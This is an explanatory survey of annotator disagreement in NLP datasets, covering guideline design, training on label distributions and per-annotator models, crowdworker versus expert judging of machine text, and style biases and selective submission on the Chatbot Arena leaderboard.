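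Prescriptive annotation moves the value judgment from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a test of moderation models, lists the definitions behind several hate speech datasets. One excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets of hate, while another covers hostile language about any group's innate characteristics. Two teams, each correctly following one of these definitions, could give opposite labels to the same attack on men. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single belief can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

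Guidelines also have gaps, which annotators must fill with their own judgment. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, had a language model check 26,902 moderation decisions against the written rules of Reddit and of 398 of its communities. The rules could also have supported the opposite decision in 18.3% of cases. In a separate test on 37,286 decisions, more detailed versions of one community's rules lowered that share by 10.8 percentage points.

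In about 6% of cases, human moderators and the moderation program made the same decision but no rule supported it, so agreement can come from shared habits as well as shared rules. These figures are rough estimates because they depend on how one language model interpreted the rules. O'Herlihy and Català also defend some of the vagueness as deliberate, because it lets moderators deal with unforeseen situations.

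### When low agreement is a fault

Under the prescriptive approach, disagreement means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear or incomplete. The dataset's makers can correct the labels, retrain the annotators or rewrite a rule, then check whether agreement rises.

Under the descriptive approach, a kappa of 0.20 can be worth publishing as evidence that people hold different views about these posts. Careless workers could produce the same score, so the researcher still has to rule out carelessness. In this experiment, the guidelines group came from the same pool of workers and reached 94% agreement, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement in the other groups. Once researchers have good reason to think people's views really differ, taking a majority vote would discard the differences they set out to measure.

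How a dataset maker should respond to low agreement therefore depends on the approach. Someone collecting people's opinions should not rewrite the question until everyone agrees. But if the aim is to apply a policy consistently, the dataset maker should fix a vague rule rather than excuse it by calling the topic subjective.

### Finding the unclear rule

An overall agreement score doesn't show which part of the guidelines is at fault. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) studied a codebook, a set of rules for labelling whether politicians' statements about European summits claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled some difficult cases in discussion without writing the answers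 down.

Tai and Li had a language model apply the rules and looked for categories where its labels often differed from the human ones. They then read a small sample of texts for each recurring difference and assigned it one of four causes:

- The model had broken a clear rule.
- The human labels were wrong or inconsistent.
- The rules were incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.
- The rules could not settle the case without a new decision about what the category should mean.

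Tai and Li rewrote a rule only when it was incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Under one rule in the summit codebook, statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something counted as descriptive, but under another, statements about the future could claim or share credit. They clarified that such a statement was descriptive only if it credited no specific actor. The clearer rule helped the model reproduce the original labels on new texts, raising its F1 score for shared credit from 0.589 to 0.653. They did not test whether the rule also helped people, and they note that a higher score doesn't prove a rule is right.

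Clearer wording can't fix every problem. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) separates vague criteria from categories that overlap. Annotators had to place each sentence from a set of sales documents in a single category, according to the reason it gave for buying. The criterion "mandatory requirement" was vague because a requirement could be legal, contractual or operational. Of the sentences that at least one of five language models marked as meeting this criterion, 38.2% had a three-to-two split.

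Categories can also overlap. A sentence describing a product that "runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" concerns both performance and user experience, but the annotators could choose only one. Of the sentences that at least one model placed in a category, 44.6% fell into two or more. Five human experts also split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the sentences in that comparison. The remedy is to allow several labels or add a rule for choosing between them. Rair and colleagues note that a descriptive project might leave both the vagueness and the overlap alone, since its purpose may be to record different interpretations.

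There is some evidence that clearer rules help people as well as models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying an incomplete codebook increased agreement among human coders, though they expect any usable set of rules to leave some ambiguity. In a project described in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), five annotators still disagreed about borderline cases after a pilot round and revised guidelines. All five gave different answers in only about 1% of cases, which the paper takes as a sign that the guidelines were not to blame. But five-way splits would also be rare if a rule had two plausible interpretations, because the annotators would divide into two groups.

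Closing the gaps also makes guidelines longer and harder to remember. Berlin and Swanda's rules for harassment alone run to more than 300 lines. Their annotators had the full text, but some still flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the rules excluded.

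## Training a model on labels that disagree

When annotators give their own opinions, a dataset can contain disagreement that better guidelines would not remove. Its makers usually aggregate the labels before training a model, but they can also train on all of them.

Suppose ten annotators label a post, and six call it hateful while four do not. The majority label is "hateful", which counts as 1 in training. The model outputs a probability p that the post is hateful, and training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly the prediction fits the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a label of 1, the formula is:

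loss = −ln p

This falls towards zero as p approaches 1, so training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty about a post that divided people six to four. Training on the label distribution uses both answers:

loss = −[0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)]

| Predicted probability of "hateful" | Loss on the majority label (nats) | Loss on the label distribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
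| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Loss is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. A prediction of 0.6 gives the lowest loss on the distribution. Training on the ten labels one at a time, without recording who gave them, has the same effect because the same formula gives their average loss.

In practice, a model learns from many similar posts. Suppose 60% of a population would call each of them hateful, and three randomly chosen people label each post. The majority label is "hateful" for 65% of the posts, and two posts with identical wording get different majority labels 46% of the time. With 25 annotators per post, the majority label is "hateful" for 85% of the posts, and with 101 annotators for 98%. In the 2008 tasks, majority votes cancelled out annotators' mistakes in the same way. Here the annotators in the minority are not mistaken,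 and 40% of the population would still reject the label "hateful" however many annotators the researcher hires.

### The Gab Hate Corpus and GoEmotions

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compares several ways of training on two datasets that use anonymous numbers to identify who gave each label.

*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy et al., 2022) describes a corpus of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 annotators. The annotators used a definition of hate speech that covered dehumanising language, incitement to violence and support for hateful ideologies, so some of their disagreement may come from applying the definition differently.

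The GoEmotions dataset (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) contains about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. Three or five of its 82 annotators labelled each comment. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), at least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Davani and colleagues used six of the emotions and treated each as a separate yes-or-no task.

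### One output for each annotator

All their models started with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They built four versions:

- The majority model has one output, trained on the majority label.
- The ensemble has a separate copy of the whole model for each annotator, trained only on that person's labels.
- The multi-label model outputs a vector with one entry per annotator. Training skips the entries of people who did not label the post.
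- The multi-task model shares one copy of BERT among all the annotators but gives each of them a small classifier of their own, called a head.

The researchers took a majority vote of the predicted labels to compare the last three models with the majority model. The table gives results for the Gab posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts whose majority label is "hateful", and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

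| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.495 | 0.688 | 0.573 | – | 20.5 min |
| Ensemble | 0.640 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.609 | 158.4 min |
| Multi-label | 0.660 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 0.607 | 22.8 min |
| Multi-task | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.632 | 22.3 min |

The ensemble did worst on majority labels, probably because some of its copies had few labels to learn from. In the multi-task model, every label helps to train the shared part. The multi-task model's lead over the majority model is larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the majority model also flags posts more readily, so it catches more hateful posts and raises more false alarms. Requiring a higher probability before the majority model flags a post might close some of the gap.

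On GoEmotions, the multi-task model beat the majority model for two of the six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four. The differences in score were small compared with the variation between runs. Averaged over the six emotions, the majority model scored 0.460 and the multi-task model 0.452 on the full data, and both scored 0.453 on the reduced data. Keeping the annotators' labels separate therefore had little effect on how well the model predicted the majority label.

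### Predicting how much people will disagree

The stronger argument for separate outputs is that they can also predict disagreement. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement about a post as the variance of its labels:

variance = (number of "yes" labels × number of "no" labels) / (total number of labels)²

The six-to-four split has a variance of 0.24, on a scale from 0 for a unanimous post to 0.25 for an even split. Applying the same formula to a model's predicted labels gives its estimate of the disagreement. A majority model has only one output, so the researchers estimated its uncertainty in two standard ways. One uses the output probability. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the model and measures how much the output changes.

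On the Gab posts, the estimates from all three multi-annotator models correlated better with the annotators' actual disagreement than those from either standard method. The ensemble did slightly better than the other two. On GoEmotions, the multi-task model beat both standard methods for every emotion except joy in the full dataset.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, without a separate output for each annotator. On the Gab posts, its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the actual disagreement, similar to those of the multi-label and multi-task models. Predicting how much people will disagree therefore doesn't require separate outputs, though they are useful for predicting who will disagree.

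No model could reach a correlation of 1 here, because a few labels per item give only a noisy measure of disagreement. Three people drawn from a population split 60–40 will all agree 28% of the time. But the multi-task model also made clear errors. Every annotator who saw "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it hateful, while only 44% of the model's heads classified it that way.

Even so, the estimates could help a website decide which posts to send to human moderators. The average predicted variance was 0.049 when the multi-task model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not.

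### Whose labels a majority vote discards

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels represent each annotator. It calculated Cohen's kappa between each person's labels and the majority labels for the same texts, using the Gab posts, the six emotions and a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators.

For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 when compared with the voted labels, and more than 450 of the sentiment annotators also had very low agreement with the vote. This suggests that voting removed more than occasional slips, although some of these annotators may have been careless, and the rarity of "disgust" may have lowered kappa.

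The sentiment dataset records the annotators' backgrounds. Agreement with the majority labels averaged a kappa of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.26. The reported test also implies about 2,390 data points, more than the number of annotators, so the significance may be overstated. There is stronger evidence that majority voting discards many individuals' judgments than that it discards those of one racial group.

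Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels, with background information about the annotators where this is safe. Their work belongs to a research programme called perspectivism, which aims to model the different views in a dataset instead of resolving them into one. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes a weak form, in which researchers collect and analyse disaggregated labels, and a strong form, in which they also train or test models on them. Most of the work it surveys concerns subjective tasks such as identifying offensive language, but some covers tasks that researchers usually consider objective, such as identifying word senses.

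### Choosing a jury

A label distribution shows how many people object to a post but not who they are. A forum for LGBTQ+ people might want to give its members' judgments more weight when a comment is about them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a system that lets a developer make this choice openly. The developer describes who should fill each seat on a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system then works out a verdict:

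1. Draw annotators at random from the dataset to fit the descriptions.
2. Predict how each of them would rate the new comment.
3. Average the predicted ratings.
4. Repeat with many other juries of the same composition, and take the median result.

Like a film recommendation system, the method predicts how a particular person would rate a comment. It uses the comment's text, the groups the person belongs to and what the model has learned from their earlier ratings. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4.

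On new comments, a standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that used only annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. As in later work on demographics, information about the individual helped much more than information about the group. The full model's errors were also more even across groups. The standard model was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full model.

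Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online moderators to choose juries and could analyse 16 of the choices. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries matching the original dataset's make-up would have, and their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from the use of a better model rather than the choice of jury. Testing the same model with a jury that matched the dataset's make-up would have separated the two effects.

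### Accuracy has a ceiling

On the six-to-four post, a model that must choose one answer can match a randomly chosen annotator at most 60% of the time. For a whole dataset, the lowest possible error is the average, over all items, of:

1 − the share of people who choose the most common label

A model's highest possible accuracy depends on what the test compares it with. If the correct answer is the majority label of three people drawn from the 60–40 population, the highest possible accuracy is 65%, and with 101 people it is 98%. Hiring more annotators can therefore bring a model's measured accuracy close to 100% even though 40% of people still disagree with its answer.

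Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxic-comment classifier scored 0.95 ROC AUC against aggregated labels but only 0.73 when the test also took account of people outside the majority. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model that is given information about who is labelling can exceed the ceiling for individual labels because it can predict different labels for different people on the same comment.

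The ceiling is hard to estimate with few labels per item. Three annotators from the 60–40 population will often agree by chance, so the minority among them makes up only 24% of the labels on average, not 40%. With ten annotators, the average is 35%. Having few labels therefore makes people seem to agree more than they do, while careless labelling makes them seem to agree less.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tested how much these problems matter on GoEmotions. With the emotions merged into seven categories, a widely available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita estimated that between 38% and 103% of that error was unavoidable, depending on the correction for noise and small samples. The share can't exceed 100%, so the top figure suggests an overestimate. After varying other settings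 too, Inoshita concluded only that at least about 33% was unavoidable. Such data can't show whether the classifier is close to the best possible.

### Scoring predictions of disagreement

Researchers need other measures to test whether a model predicts how annotators split. The Learning with Disagreements contests, which began in 2021, have tried several. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third contest, which covered sarcasm, irony in nine languages, paraphrases, and the VariErr inference data. Teams predicted the label distribution for each item in one task and the label a particular annotator had given in the other.

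Earlier contests had scored distributions with cross-entropy. One drawback of this measure is that a perfect prediction scores zero for a unanimous post but 0.67 for the six-to-four post. For irony and inference, the 2025 contest instead used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 90% "hateful" for the six-to-four post is off by 0.3 on each label, so its distance is 0.6. For rating scales, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the predicted and actual ratings are. If everyone rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting 3 gives a distance of 1 and predicting 6 gives a distance of 4.

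Having few labels also distorts these scores. Three annotators from the 60–40 population most often split two to one, so a model that predicts 67% gets a better average Manhattan score than one that predicts the true 60%.

Fifteen teams took part. The overall winner, Sorensen and Choi's Opt-ICL, gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, which greatly improved its predictions. Demographic information had almost no effect. The three best teams worked out the label distributions from predictions for individual annotators.

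Predicting individual annotators' labels was still difficult. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the VariErr data, where the same four people had labelled everything, the best system reduced the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. The leading systems on VariErr also used the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack. As Leonardelli and colleagues point out, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the systems would predict new annotators' labels.

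### Grouping annotators who agree

Davani and colleagues suggested grouping similar annotators when there are too many to model separately. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, sorted the annotators into three or five clusters, and took a majority vote within each cluster. They then trained models to predict each cluster's label.

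Clustering annotators gives a model more examples per output, which helps when some annotators have labelled few texts. In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, one of the eleven annotators had labelled 46.3% of the texts and another only 3.9%. Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, but only 15 had enough annotators to need clustering. On the 13 of these that were not in English, a multi-task model with one head per cluster beat one with a head per annotator nine times. For the two English datasets, they took the comparison scores from earlier papers.

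Clustering looks even better when compared with majority training, but some of the majority models had apparently failed to learn. On the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, the majority model had an F1 score of 0.235, averaged over the three labels, and labelling every tweet "negative" would have scored 0.237. The clustered multi-task model scored 0.625. The majority models for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and the Gab posts also did almost exactly as well as they would have by always giving the most common label.

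Belay and colleagues tested all their models against majority labels, so the scores show little about whether clustering preserves minority views. Voting within a cluster can also override an annotator whose opinions match no cluster well.

### Costs, and when a majority label is enough

Measuring disagreement well requires more labels per item, so the same budget covers fewer items. At ten labels each, the 86,529 labels in the Gab Hate Corpus would have covered only about 8,650 posts. Modelling individual annotators requires many labels from each person. In GoEmotions, 29 annotators gave fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some never chose a particular emotion, so the model's output heads for those annotators had no positive examples of that emotion to learn from.

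Modelling annotators individually also puts their privacy at risk. A model of one annotator's judgments about hate speech is also a model of that person's opinions, and a pool of 18 people offers little anonymity. Davani and colleagues also warn that a developer could identify the heads that often dissent and give them less weight, which might sideline minority views even more than majority voting does.

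Even when a model predicts what share of people would object to a post, a website must still either keep the post or remove it. Someone has to decide whether 40% objecting is enough to remove it, and whose objections count. Reward models pose a similar problem because they combine different people's preferences into one score. Predicting the distribution of labels at least lets a developer change the threshold later without collecting new ones.

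A majority label is enough when most disagreement comes from mistakes, as with the senses of "president" in the 2008 data. It can also be enough when annotators apply a clear policy, or when the developer wants the most common opinion and doesn't need to know how many annotators disagreed with it.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) proposes testing a model against the majority label when annotators' agreement on a question (Krippendorff's alpha) is at least 0.667, and against the label distribution otherwise. On 300 TikTok posts, annotators agreed well on whether a post was political (0.81) but less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model did equally well on the political question, but the smaller one came much closer to the annotators' label distribution on intolerance.

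The rule is easy to apply, but a low alpha doesn't show why people disagree, and alpha can be high even when a few posts are deeply disputed. Collecting many labels from two separate groups of annotators for a small sample is more informative, as Nie and colleagues did for natural language inference.

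## Crowdworkers as judges of machine-written text

Researchers also ask crowdworkers to score texts so that they can compare the programs that wrote them. They usually average the scores, and an average can hide disagreement just as a majority label does. Four formats are common:

- On a rating scale, the judge gives each text a score, such as 1 to 5 for fluency. This measures how good a text seems on its own, but one judge's 3 may be another's 4.
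- In a ranking, the judge puts several texts in order. Strictness no longer matters, but the order doesn't show whether even the best text is any good.
- In a choice between two texts, the judge only picks the better one. For *TuringAdvice* (2020), workers compared a model's advice on a personal problem with a human's and said which was more helpful. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.
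- In error marking, the judge highlights each mistake and records its type and severity, and the researcher turns these into a score. This is slow, but it shows why a text lost points.

The annual WMT machine translation contest began in 2006 with five-point scales for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives). It used rankings from 2008 to 2016 and then a continuous scale for adequacy, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

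The five-point scale was the most common choice for rating stories, puns and other open-ended writing. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 and found that 24 used it. Nineteen of those labelled only the ends of the scale, so workers had to decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 meant.

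The criteria leave room for interpretation too. In their own experiments, Karpinska and colleagues defined coherence as how well the sentences of a story fit together. A detective story might have sentences that each follow smoothly from the last but never mention the murder after the halfway point. Using the same definition, a reader who checks neighbouring sentences might give it a 5, and one who follows the plot might give it a 2. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, notes widespread confusion over the names of such criteria and questions whether a text has an objective quality at all.

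### Guessing who wrote a text

Whether a person or a program wrote a text is a matter of fact, so researchers can check judges' answers. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five stories, local news articles or recipes each. Some were by people and the rest by one of two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 or the newer GPT-3. Workers labelled each text "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine, and explained their answers.

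Workers who saw GPT-2's texts were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing. The GPT-3 group called about two-thirds of all texts human. They labelled 36% of GPT-3's stories as machine-written and, given their overall guesses, must have labelled about 40% of the human stories the same way.

Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 of the explanations. Of these reasons, 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned content. Some workers took grammar mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

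The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Written advice on what to look for brought accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts, each with the answer and an explanation, brought it to 55%, and practice with pairs of human and machine texts brought it to 53%. Only the practice texts with answers made a statistically significant difference overall, and the difference was not significant within any of the three genres. Workers given this training also paid more attention to content, and the share of their reasons that concerned it doubled to 50%.

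A score of 50% could mean that the workers missed clues, or that passages of little more than 100 words contained hardly any. Giving experts the same test would have helped to separate these explanations. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained judges identified GPT-2 text 71.4% of the time, but that work used a different set-up. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. The mismatch between the workers' reasons and the models' weaknesses is of more lasting interest, because a worker who scores "quality" by checking the spelling will also misjudge a fluent text full of false statements.

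### English teachers and Mechanical Turk workers

Karpinska and colleagues compared crowdworkers with experts on a different task, rating stories. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit and, for each, one story by a person and one by a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on such material. Three workers, all in English-speaking countries and with good records on the platform, rated each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers ran the task for the human stories three times, on different days and with new workers each time. The experts were three English teachers, who rated the same stories.

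| Judges | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
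| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt. The teachers marked them down heavily for this, but workers who saw only GPT-2's stories hardly did. A researcher who compared these workers' ratings with the day 1 ratings of human stories would have concluded that the human stories were more relevant, while one who used the day 3 ratings would have found no difference.

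Such swings can occur even though each row for the workers is based on 600 ratings, because the average depends heavily on which busy workers turn up that day. Most workers rated only one or two stories, and a few very busy ones rated more than half. Many workers also hurried, and on average 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions.

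Expertise explains only part of the gap between workers and teachers. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they rated GPT-2 clearly lower on everything except grammar, and the differences were 60% to 70% as large as the teachers'. The teachers could also compare the two kinds of story, since they had rated all the human stories a week before they saw GPT-2's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. To isolate the effect of expertise, the researchers could have had the same workers rate both sets a week apart.

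Teachers were not much more expensive. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with them and $144 with Mechanical Turk workers.

### Translators who mark errors

Freitag and colleagues re-examined the WMT contest of 2020, in which programs translated news from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each language pair they took ten versions of the texts, including two or three by human translators. Professional translators highlighted up to five errors in each segment (usually a sentence), and each error added points:

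| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to analyse | 25 |
| Major error, such as a mistranslation | 5 |
| Minor error, such as an awkward phrase | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of personal preference | 0 |

A sentence with one mistranslated word, one awkward phrase and the wrong style of quotation mark scores 6.1. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" counts as a major error because it changes the meaning.

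Separate groups of crowdworkers and professionals also scored the segments on an ordinary scale from 0 to 6. The differences in the results are clearest for the human translations. These included one of the two English versions and a German version that linguists had made by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could.

| Judges and method | Rank of the reworded German version | Rank of the English version |
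|---|---|---|
| Original contest | 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | 5th of 10 | 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, error marking | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every program's output. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

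The original contest does not clearly show that crowdworkers judge translations badly. Its judges for German were researchers and translators, and the crowdworkers who judged English compared each text with another English translation rather than with the Chinese original. The comparison between the two groups who used the 0–6 scale is fairer, although each segment had three ratings from professionals and only one from crowdworkers. More ratings would have reduced the noise in the crowdworkers' scores, but not a shared preference for literal translation.

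The professionals produced similar rankings with either method, so the choice of judges seems to have mattered more than the method. Error marking still gives information that a single score can't. Among the programs translating into German, eTranslation made the least serious fluency errors but came fourth for accuracy. Someone who mainly wants readable German could choose it based on these marks, while someone who needs a reliable contract could use the same marks to choose a more accurate program.

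The points also depend on a value judgment about how much major errors should count. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for these errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the programs. Professionals differed in how strictly they applied the scheme. The harshest judge of the Chinese–English texts gave 79% more penalty points per segment than the most lenient, though both judged similar amounts of text from the same programs.

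### Missed errors and different tastes

Judges can disagree about a text because some missed something a careful expert would see, or because they value different things. Averaging their scores hides which of these happened. Suppose ten people read a story in which a man dies in the first line and orders dinner in the last. Six don't notice and give it 5 for coherence, while four notice and give it 2, so the average is 3.8. For likability, six enjoy the story and give it 5, while four are bored and give it 2, so the average is again 3.8.

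Hiring another hundred judges would make the average ratings for likability and coherence more precise. The added precision is worth paying for when rating likability, because the average estimates how much readers enjoy the story. A more precise coherence average would only give a better estimate of how many people overlook a contradiction, such as a character ordering dinner after he has died.

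Researchers can remedy missed errors by training the judges, giving them a text to compare with, or having experts mark the errors. Crowdworkers may be suitable for some criteria but not others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a finding that they struggle to judge whether a text is useful or repeats itself. Sometimes judges miss errors because of how the task is designed. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that judges who see one sentence at a time can't catch an error that shows only across several.

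Training judges out of their tastes makes no sense. If judges value different things, the researcher needs to recruit more judges from the text's intended readers and describe who they are. For example, children and their parents may want different bedtime stories, and averaging each group's ratings separately would show this.

Asking judges to point to the passage behind a low score, and showing it to the other judges, can help to tell the two cases apart. Karpinska and colleagues tried something similar with two of their teachers, who met to rescore 60 items on which they had disagreed most. For about 20% of the items, one teacher gave a different score from before and attributed the change to a lapse. They discussed the items still in dispute and reached agreement on 80% of them, though one may sometimes have given way to the other. The remaining disagreements were due to differences in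 how strict the teachers were. A clearer definition of "grammar" would have settled one dispute, which was about slang that suited the prompt but broke the rules of formal grammar.

The researchers left likability out of this meeting because they considered it too subjective. The three teachers had shown no agreement beyond chance about which stories were likable (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01 for the human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's). Yet their average likability rating was 0.73 points higher for the human stories. Averages over hundreds of texts can therefore reveal a difference between two writers even when the score for any single text mostly reflects the rater's taste.

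### Public voting on chat models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It collects judgments from anyone who visits its website. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Visitors get no guidelines, so they decide for themselves what makes an answer better.

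Arena estimates the strength of all models together from the results of their contests, because counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players in sports. On Arena's chess-style scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 2 points should win 50.3%. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings, the top two models in early September 2026 were Claude Fable 5 at 1507 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505. Their margins of error were 5 and 4 points, so they were effectively tied.

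Less is known about the voters. Arena says the site collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months. When it adopted its present name, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, and later in 2026 it reported totals of more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, so the people who vote may differ from those who don't. The figures don't include the voters' ages, jobs or expertise.

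### Length and style

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation behind the rankings. For each vote, they measured the difference in length as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The calculation treats headings, bold text and lists similarly. It then estimates how much each feature helps an answer to win and how strong each model is after accounting for style. Length had by far the largest effect. With these adjustments, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

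In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the list of features. The effect of length was still more than five times that of any other feature. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

Some voters prefer longer answers because they like detail, and others may be impressed by a long answer because they missed its mistakes. Longer answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment for length penalises good work. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials. One such trial could show voters the same answer with and without padding.

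Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It presents these votes as wrong, citing winning answers that contained false statements. But Surge would have disagreed with about 50% of random votes between two answers, so the figure may reflect how the company chose the votes or counted ties, as well as careless voting.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

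A developer can also improve its position by entering many models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 models in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that one version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

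Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the models are identical, because the winner is probably the one with the luckiest votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. With margins that large, the best of two identical models should score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. If the margins were 5 points, the best of 27 would score only about 5 points too high.

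Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In its reply, Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would vanish as new votes came in. It also noted that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

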